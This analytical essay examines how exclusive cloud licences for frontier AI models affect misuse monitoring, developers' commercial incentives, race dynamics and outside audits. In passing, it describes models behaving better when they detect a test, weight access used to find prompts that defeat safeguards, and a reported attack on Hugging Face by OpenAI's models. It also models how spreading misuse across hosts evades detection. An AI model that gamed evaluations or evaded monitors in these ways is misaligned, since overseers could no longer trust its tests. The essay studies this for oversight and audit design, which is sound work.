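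A developer with several partners should lose less by punishing one of them. If it gets a third of its computing power and sales from each of three clouds, it can suspend one and survive on the other two. Anthropic's experience with Amazon suggests that this advantage has limits. Anthropic already sold Claude through three clouds when it required Bedrock customers to share their data with Anthropic, but the rule was gone within about five months. The companies haven't explained the change, and Anthropic may have been satisfied with AWS's monitoring.

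Dependence on the partner's computers weakens the developer, but an exclusive licence doesn't have to create that dependence. A developer could license its weights to one company and rent most of its machines from others. OpenAI moved in this direction in 2025, when it became free to use other clouds while Microsoft's licence was still exclusive. It was probably better placed to enforce a safety rule at the end of that year than in 2022, although it still had the same number of licensed partners.

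### Misuse spread over several hosts

A developer sees all the traffic on a service it runs, but on a cloud provider's service it sees only what the contract allows. For example, Anthropic sees none of the traffic to its Fable models on Bedrock. Someone who wants to avoid attention can exploit this by spreading their work across several hosts.

Anthropic said that the distillation campaigns it exposed in February 2026 used networks of fraudulent accounts, which spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' clouds.

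In a simple model, splitting traffic among hosts makes the attacker harder to detect. Suppose that each monitor counts suspicious requests and raises an alarm when the count is three standard deviations above normal, and that a campaign would raise the count by four standard deviations if one monitor saw all the traffic. If *k* hosts share both the campaign and the ordinary traffic equally, the campaign raises each host's count by only 4/√k standard deviations, because each host's share of the campaign is *k* times smaller but the chance variation in its count is only √k times smaller.

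| Who monitors the traffic | Rise in each monitor's count | Chance that at least one raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor sees everything | 4.0 standard deviations | 84% |
| Developer and one partner, separately | 2.8 | 68% |
| Developer and three partners, separately | 2.0 | 50% |

On these assumptions, an exclusive licence makes misuse easier to spot than three licences would, even though the developer and its partner each see only half the traffic. Sharing information helps more, since four companies that pooled their counts would be back at 84%, well above an exclusive pair that did not share. A real attacker could avoid detection more easily by sending most of the work to whichever host monitors least, which is possible as soon as there are two hosts.

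Pooling evidence of misuse is hard because privacy is part of what cloud providers sell. A bank that chose Bedrock to keep its data inside AWS will not want AWS to forward its prompts to Anthropic. Where nobody can read the prompts, as with OpenAI's cybersecurity models on Bedrock, any warning would have to come from an automated filter. A host that closes an account could still share the payment details, the internet addresses and a description of the pattern it found without sharing prompts, which might be enough for other companies to find related accounts. The hosts would also need a way to correct mistakes, because one host's false alarm could otherwise cut an innocent customer off everywhere.

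Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators of the distillation campaigns with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It did so voluntarily, when its own product was under attack. It is unclear whether hosts share information as readily, for example whether AWS tells Anthropic which Fable customers it has suspended, or whether Google would learn that the same people had been banned from Bedrock. A licence could require each host to report serious misuse to the developer within a day, and the developer could then warn the others. The developer is well suited to this role because it has a contract with every host, while the hosts are rivals with little reason to help one another.

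## How does an exclusive partner change the developer's incentives?

A developer that relies on one partner for money and computers has more to lose from delay. Testimony in a 2026 trial showed how heavily OpenAI had relied on Microsoft, but it did not show Microsoft using this reliance to make OpenAI less careful. The companies' contracts are more revealing because, for several years, they made both companies' rights depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. This gave each company reasons to hurry that had nothing to do with safety.

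### The entrenchment argument

The case against exclusivity rests on four premises:

- The partner supplies most of the developer's money and computers.
- The partner earns more when the developer sells more.
- The partner can approve or block the developer's major decisions.
- The developer cannot leave quickly or cheaply.

If all four are true, a safety test that delays a product costs both companies money, and the developer has no other partner to turn to if this one objects. Managers at the developer who know that the partner will supply next year's computers may cut the test short without being ordered to.

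An exclusive partner worsens a developer's incentives only to the extent that one dominant backer can put more pressure on it than several smaller ones could. A developer that raises the same amount from several partners still needs revenue, and its investors still dislike delay.

### What Microsoft spent and earned

The best evidence on money comes from Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping them. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would be "upwards of $100 billion" by the end of June 2026, according to the technology news site GeekWire. That total includes $13 billion in investment commitments, the data centres Microsoft built and the cost of hosting OpenAI's models.

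Wetter put Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion up to March 2025. A broader estimate by The Information, which adds server rentals and sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, exceeded $30 billion for 2023 to 2025. These figures cover different periods, so subtracting one from another would not give a profit or loss. But Microsoft had evidently spent far more than it earned back, and it needed OpenAI to keep selling.

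Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company saw its AI partner's weekly revenue trends and customer updates, so it could have seen the effect of a postponed launch within days.

However, the partner has less money at risk than the headline sum suggests. One cloud company wrote in internal documents that it would recover its capital costs even if the developer defaulted, because it could resell the computing time or use the computers itself. A partner in that position would lose less by letting a developer wait.

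### Approval rights that Microsoft never used to refuse

Under cross-examination, Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity and held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions. Wetter added that Microsoft had never rejected a request.

That record could mean that Microsoft let OpenAI run itself, or that OpenAI's executives knew what Microsoft would accept and asked for nothing else. Evidence that OpenAI dropped plans before asking Microsoft would support the second explanation, but the reported testimony contains none. The rights Wetter described covered corporate transactions, such as restructurings, and there is no sign that they extended to release dates or safety budgets.

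Microsoft's informal influence was probably greater than its formal rights. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no board seat or vote. But it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and its licence would have let them continue much of their work. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A broad licence thus weakened the board's power over its chief executive, because employees could move to a partner that already had the technology. A law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal had not been about product safety, so the episode shows that a partner can affect a developer's governance, but not that Microsoft overrode a safety decision.

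Musk's lawyers argued that the approval rights amounted to control, but the court did not settle the point. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk then announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The appeal will probably depend on whether he sued in time, and the testimony about money and approval rights remains useful evidence whatever the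 outcome.

### What leaving would cost

Developers usually promise to spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's own services. The FTC calls this circular spending. Its staff collected the amounts that had been publicly reported by January 2025:

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
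| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic has two partners, neither of them exclusive, yet it makes promises similar to those of a developer with an exclusive partner. Its advantage is that neither partner supplies nearly all of its capital.

Moving between clouds is also slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and FTC staff found signs that it was still doing so in December 2020, 17 months later. Their evidence is thin, just a note reading "move to azure" attached to a change in OpenAI's public code. The obstacle posed by chips is better documented. Amazon and Google each offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that writes software for those chips has to rewrite part of it before leaving. Anthropic faces this problem with Amazon's Trainium chips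 even though it has several partners.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted to publish the study but rejected the part that discusses switching costs. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a quick study of five companies could not support predictions about an industry, and advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed. Their objection is a fair criticism of the staff's guesses about how the partnerships might affect competition. It does not affect the findings on spending commitments, which are in a part that both commissioners supported, or the fact that some chips are available from only one cloud.

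OpenAI described its dependence on Microsoft in a document for investors. It wrote that Microsoft supplies "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*, and warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. A spokesperson called this a standard legal risk factor, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. Companies do tend to list every risk they can think of.

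OpenAI was able to loosen its arrangement with Microsoft three times between January 2025 and April 2026, but it seems to have taken on new obligations in exchange. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

### Can a dependent developer afford to wait?

Spending commitments affect a developer's caution indirectly. The developer owes the money whether or not it launches a product, so a commitment shortens the delay it can survive, even though a delay would lose the same number of sales without the commitment.

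Suppose a developer earns $2.2 billion a month from its existing models and owes $2.6 billion a month for computers and staff. While it holds back its next model, its reserves shrink by $400 million a month, so with $1.2 billion in reserve it can wait three months. A partner could give it more time by lending money, deferring bills or cutting prices. The partner could also refuse to help until the model ships.

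Defenders of exclusivity argue that a developer with a rich, committed partner doesn't need each release to pay for the next, and that no rival cloud can undercut it with the same model. They say the developer can therefore spend the extra income on safety research and take longer over tests. Some of the benefit is real, as FTC staff found that some cloud companies gave their partners much larger discounts than certain advertised ones.

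GPT-4's release partly supports the idea that an exclusive partner's money lets a developer delay a launch to work on safety. OpenAI has said that it spent six months making the model safer before launching it in March 2023, when it depended on Microsoft for nearly everything, so its funding evidently allowed a long delay. But the licence also let Microsoft test the model on users in India during that time and put it into Bing five weeks before OpenAI's own launch.

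The published terms don't require a developer to spend secure income on safety. The developer could instead spend it on a larger model, which a partner that profits from sales would usually prefer. A partner that wanted the safety benefit could reserve a fixed share of its investment for testing, or agree in advance to defer payments during a safety delay.

### The AGI clause

One term of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was supposed to limit commercial pressure. Microsoft's licence originally covered only technology from before artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined roughly as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached that point. The most powerful models would therefore stay under the control of a charity.

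The AGI clause gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withhold its strongest model from Microsoft, which is rare in a licence. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI too early, and a threat to use in negotiations. Microsoft had reason to earn what it could before the declaration and then to dispute it. Even a board that declared AGI in good faith would have started a dispute with the company that ran its computers.

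The companies later added a financial test. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, The Information reported an agreement that required systems able to generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, around $100 billion. FTC staff cite a reported cap of $92 billion on Microsoft's share of the profits, so OpenAI could probably have ended Microsoft's rights only when Microsoft was close to collecting everything it was due. This was a poor trigger for safety because a model can be dangerous long before it is that profitable, and because OpenAI would have had to sell harder before it could stop sharing with Microsoft.

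In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised the AGI clause in their agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. Microsoft would now keep its rights to models and products after AGI, but verification would end its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The panel made a false declaration harder, but OpenAI would have gained a lot financially from reaching AGI sooner and from persuading the experts that it had. Because Microsoft would also receive the later models, the clause no longer kept the most powerful systems away from a commercial partner.

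On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes both statements, took the second to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect (Willison 2026). He is probably right about the payments and the exclusivity. The companies have not said whether AGI would still end Microsoft's research rights, if it has kept any.

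| Version | Who would decide | What AGI would end | What it encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology | An early declaration by OpenAI; quick sales by Microsoft |
| Reported profit test | The board, once the returns were in reach | The same | More sales before OpenAI could withhold anything |
| October 2025 | An expert panel, after OpenAI's declaration | Exclusivity, revenue share and research rights | Reaching AGI sooner and convincing the panel |
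| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the published terms show | Nothing announced | Sales, however capable the models are |

The latest version removes the bonus for speed, which is an improvement, but it also caps the total payments. Suppose OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue up to a total of $40 billion (both figures are invented). If it expects to reach the cap before 2030, an extra dollar of sales doesn't increase what it pays overall, so it keeps the whole dollar instead of 80 cents. Delaying a product therefore costs OpenAI slightly more.

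### A model of the race

Competition between developers may matter more than any clause in the licence. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this competition as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

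A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.5, for a payoff of about 0.5. Staying behind would give the follower only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it overtakes. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.6, where the follower gets 0.3 either way and has no reason to race. The leader then wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

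More generally, when the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower gains from overtaking if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is how much the follower minds losing. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader chooses full safety.

A licence can change both the developer's lead and the partner's enmity. A partner that receives research methods can catch up, which shrinks the lead. A partner that owns part of the developer loses less if the developer wins, which lowers its enmity. Microsoft, for example, held about 27% of OpenAI after October 2025. The table uses invented values to show how the two effects combine when the partner is the follower.

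| Situation | Lead | Follower's enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected rival | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Partner that learns the methods but owns no shares | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Partner that learns the methods and owns shares | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Partner that owns shares but learns little | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0% |

On these numbers, the safest partner is an investor that cannot copy the developer, and a licence that includes research methods can be less safe than no partnership.

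The number of teams also affects the risk. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 53% with three, because the top two of three teams tend to be closer in capability. A single team would choose full safety. Surprisingly, the paper also finds that information increases the risk. If the same two teams knew neither their own capability nor each other's, both would choose full safety, because a team that can't tell how close the race is gains too little on average by reducing safety. Partners that exchange staff and performance figures know a great deal about each other's position.

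The model leaves out much of what a licence does. It assumes a single race for one prize, whereas real developers release a series of products and can recover from coming second. It also treats every disaster as equally bad for every team, and it has no customers, contracts or regulators. It is more useful for showing which changes encourage caution than for estimating actual risk.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) applies similar reasoning to publication. Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term by spreading useful technology, but he worried about the period just before very advanced AI. If everyone can use the leader's code and methods, the leader has no margin for safety measures that take time or reduce performance. A developer with a six-month lead, by contrast, can pause for up to six months and still be first.

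This supports keeping weights and methods from rivals, though it doesn't favour having one licensee over having none. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long term, which suggests treating that information differently from weights and other methods. An exclusive licence that restricted safety research along with the weights would lose the benefit of that openness.

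### Fewer racers, or only fewer sellers?

Exclusivity limits how many companies can sell a developer's models. It makes the race between AI developers safer only if it also stops someone from building a competing model.

Some evidence suggests that partnerships with developers limited cloud companies' own model development. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft "can now" pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which implies that an earlier term had restricted it. FTC staff also found that executives at another company treated their investment in a developer as a substitute for building their own model, agreeing that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI.

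But the cloud company that called its partnership a "bridge" meant to compete later, and Microsoft's history shows how such a partnership can work. In a June 2019 memo that became a trial exhibit, Microsoft executives warned that the company was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. They wrote that without OpenAI, gaps in experience and talent would make Microsoft's own programme slow and risky. Microsoft invested, and within six months the two companies had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. The partnership delayed Microsoft's entry as a separate competitor, but it also made OpenAI a much stronger rival to Google, so it quite possibly increased the number of serious competitors in the race.

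The delay ended soon after the restriction was lifted. Microsoft had already listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that the company had its own frontier models by June 2026. The computing thresholds in the October agreement left Microsoft plenty of room to develop them, because the companies had set the thresholds far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

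Exclusivity reduced the number of sellers for about five and a half years and may have kept Microsoft out of the race for part of that time. It probably did little for safety while it lasted. In the model, the leader's caution depends on the gap to its closest rival, so holding back a distant competitor doesn't affect that caution, and OpenAI's closest rivals were Google and Anthropic. Microsoft's late entry could matter more, because the company has had years of access to a leading developer's models and, for part of that time, its research methods.

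### Did the end of exclusivity ease the pressure?

OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft in some ways. It no longer needs Microsoft's permission to sell through other clouds, so a dispute with Microsoft would threaten less of its income. Microsoft can no longer gain or lose billions depending on whether a panel thinks OpenAI has reached AGI. If OpenAI wanted to hold back a model for another month of testing, no single company could punish it as much as Microsoft once could.

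OpenAI's total obligations have grown. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion agreement with AWS, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Including the $250 billion it promised to Azure, OpenAI has committed $388 billion to two cloud companies. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation depends on the company generating more cash than it spends before its infrastructure bills peak. A delay for safety reasons makes that deadline harder to meet.

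The amendment also ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI, so OpenAI has more reason to win customers itself or through Amazon and Google than to leave them with Azure. Microsoft can now earn more by steering customers towards its own models. The two companies used to profit from each other's sales and are now more direct competitors, which means higher enmity in the race model.

The end of exclusivity did not cause all of this. OpenAI made the $250 billion promise while Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which creates its own pressure to grow. Anthropic, which has never had an exclusive cloud partner, filed confidentially on 1 June 2026 to list its shares, according to PitchBook. The cost of training and running frontier models puts both companies under pressure to earn revenue. The 2026 change probably left OpenAI freer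 to resist any one partner but under more commercial pressure overall.

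## What outside checks survive an exclusive licence?

All four main outside checks on a frontier model can survive an exclusive licence: testing by evaluators who have an arrangement with the developer, study by independent researchers who don't, probing by rival companies, and investigation of the partnership by competition authorities. Secrecy keeps out most evaluators and researchers, but a developer can be just as secretive with several partners or none. Exclusivity removes only the scrutiny by other companies that would otherwise have received the weights, and it tends to attract the attention of competition authorities.

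### The objections to the GPT-3 licence

Critics attacked Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 as soon as the companies announced it in September 2020. Elon Musk wrote that it seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk, Others, Criticize Microsoft's Exclusive License for OpenAI's GPT-3*. InfoQ (2020) reported that others joked that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI".

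Researchers had less access to GPT-3 than to its predecessor, GPT-2, whose full 1.5-billion-parameter version anyone could download. GeekWire reported that only Microsoft would get GPT-3's code and underlying advances. Everyone else had to use the API, which was still in beta and had a waiting list. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

The licence did not cause most of this loss, because OpenAI had launched the API three months earlier, in June 2020, without publishing GPT-3's weights. But the partnership may have made that choice harder to reverse. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), summarises the companies' 2023 agreement. One sentence begins "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models", and the CMA redacted the rest as confidential. The missing words may well concern publication,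 since the October 2025 agreement explicitly allowed OpenAI to publish some weights.

Researchers with API access could still send GPT-3 any prompt and record the answers. That is enough to measure how often a model invents facts, repeats stereotypes or helps with a harmful request. They couldn't examine the model's internal workings as they could with GPT-2, or keep a fixed copy so that others could repeat an experiment years later. They depended on OpenAI to approve their accounts and keep them open, but they didn't need Microsoft's permission. By contrast, the owner of the patents behind BRCA genetic tests could stop other laboratories from offering the tests.

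Researchers today can also download an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier. They can use it to study general questions, such as how easily retraining removes safeguards, but it won't reveal a flaw unique to one closed model.

### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

In early 2024, most outside audits of leading models used only "black-box" access, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, and information about how the company built and deployed it.

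| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Test how the model responds to chosen prompts | Rare failures, hidden abilities, and good behaviour put on for a test |
| Internal activations | Look for signs of what the model is representing as it works | Anything that current methods can't interpret |
| Weights | Retrain the model, and calculate which inputs would make it fail | Faults in the surrounding product, and the company's conduct |
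| Company records and staff | Check training data, monitoring logs and past incidents | Whatever nobody recorded or mentioned |

If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an auditor who sees only its outputs can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. An auditor who can retrain the model on a few examples of compliance can find out, because a model that has the knowledge will probably reveal it after that training. Access to the weights also lets the auditor calculate how a small change to a prompt would change the answer, and use the result to guide the search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards.

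Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. They can help an auditor when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, which makes its answers misleading. The auditor might find a pattern in the activations that appears only when the model detects a test. Methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect, so such a pattern would be a reason to investigate further, not proof of deception.

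*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough.

The debate has since shifted from the depth of auditors' access to its timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It says such tests could not have caught problems like those behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally, and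 many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers and stands to gain from more of this work, but the Hugging Face attack is a strong example of the problem it describes.

A developer can let an auditor retrain a model or read its activations on the developer's own machines, without giving the auditor a commercial licence or a copy of the weights. An exclusive licence could forbid this access, but a partner would gain little commercially from the ban.

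### How much do extra reviewers find?

Suppose each independent reviewer has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. Five reviewers would all miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one would find it about 67% of the time. A developer that admits only one outside reviewer instead of five would therefore reduce the chance of finding the flaw from about 67% to 20%.

The gain shrinks if the reviewers use the same methods, because they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose they all run a standard set of tests that can reveal only a quarter of flaws, and each reviewer finds 80% of those. Each reviewer still finds 20% of all flaws (0.25 × 0.8), but five reviewers together find only about 25%, because the tests can't reveal the rest.

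Let *q* be the chance that one reviewer finds a given flaw. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If some flaws are easier to find than others, the average of this chance over all flaws is lower than it would be if every flaw had the mean *q*.

| How easy the flaws are to find | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally easy (20% each) | 20% | 36% | 67% |
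| Half at 35%, half at 5% | 20% | 34% | 56% |
| A quarter at 80%, the rest impossible | 20% | 24% | 25% |

Two reviewers with unrelated methods would find 36% of flaws, which is more than five reviewers would find if they all relied on the standard tests in the last row. A developer choosing a second evaluator should therefore look for one that works differently from the first.

AI companies do share methods. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that a few public benchmarks recur in developers' tests for biological risk. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it in their own specialities. If the test doesn't cover a dangerous skill, every company that relies on it will overlook that skill.

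The advantage of standard tests is that their results can be compared. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A sensible compromise would be for evaluators to run a small common set of tests and spend the rest of their time on their own ideas.

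Licensing to three companies instead of one would add two potential reviewers, but all three would probably run many of the same public benchmarks, and all would profit from selling the model. Two evaluators with different methods would probably find more flaws, and admitting them would not give any other company commercial rights.

### Evaluators under an exclusive licence

OpenAI's history shows that evaluators can work alongside an exclusive partner. In a post on external testing, OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning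 a model writes out before it answers.

Although Microsoft's licence was still exclusive at the time, OpenAI took part on broadly similar terms to Anthropic, which had several cloud partners. This is the closest available comparison, and it suggests that exclusivity does little to keep evaluators out.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes reported that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR is allowed to publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, but it decides what falls into them.

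These terms are better than the earlier ones. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it made no redactions.

METR published the first results of its deeper access on 5 November. Its staff had spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and had held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

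In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only API access could hardly have reached that conclusion, because it depended on internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

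However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

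Anthropic has never had an exclusive cloud partner, so exclusivity can't explain these redactions. Anthropic attributed them to competition between developers, which would remain even if it licensed its models to every cloud company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says evaluators can examine information that the company can't make public and then share reasoned conclusions about the risks. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

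### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people inside OpenAI for four months; selected models, training data and records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI |
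| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only |

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the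 team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage people who know about a problem from speaking up. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Outside assessors can publish only some of what they learn about OpenAI's models. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although a safety committee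 of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but everyone else learns of the problems later.

The assessors also differ in independence. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

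OpenAI made these agreements after Microsoft's exclusivity had ended, so they don't show whether an exclusive partner would object. They show that a developer can open its records to outsiders without licensing anything to a rival. Both developers can stop inviting evaluators when the current agreements end. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Such support might make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill.

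### Does this access reach a partner's versions?

Outside evaluators who work with a developer may never see the models its partner has built. The pilot that Transluce describes covers OpenAI's own models and tests, and METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one of its own training runs. OpenAI does not appear to have arranged for evaluators to inspect versions that a cloud partner has retrained.

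This matters most under a licence to modify, such as Microsoft's, because retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, even unintentionally. The product around the model matters too. Solaiman pointed out that an AI agent combines a model with other software, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. In 2022, Microsoft was running GPT-4 on Bing in India, which an evaluator could have missed even after reading every safety test at OpenAI.

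Outsiders can buy access to an altered version that the partner sells, but not to one that it uses only internally. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft had rights to some models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. A partner could therefore, in principle, hold a model that an assessor like Transluce could publish nothing about.

A developer could fix much of this by making its partner agree, before receiving the weights, to admit the same evaluators on the same terms. But a partner that supplies most of the developer's computers might refuse.

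### Rivals as a check

VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic explained that designing realistic tests involves too many choices for any single research team to explore. Its testers found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than one of Anthropic's own Claude models, so rivals don't always favour their own models. Neither company needed a licence to the other's weights, and Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models did not prevent the tests.

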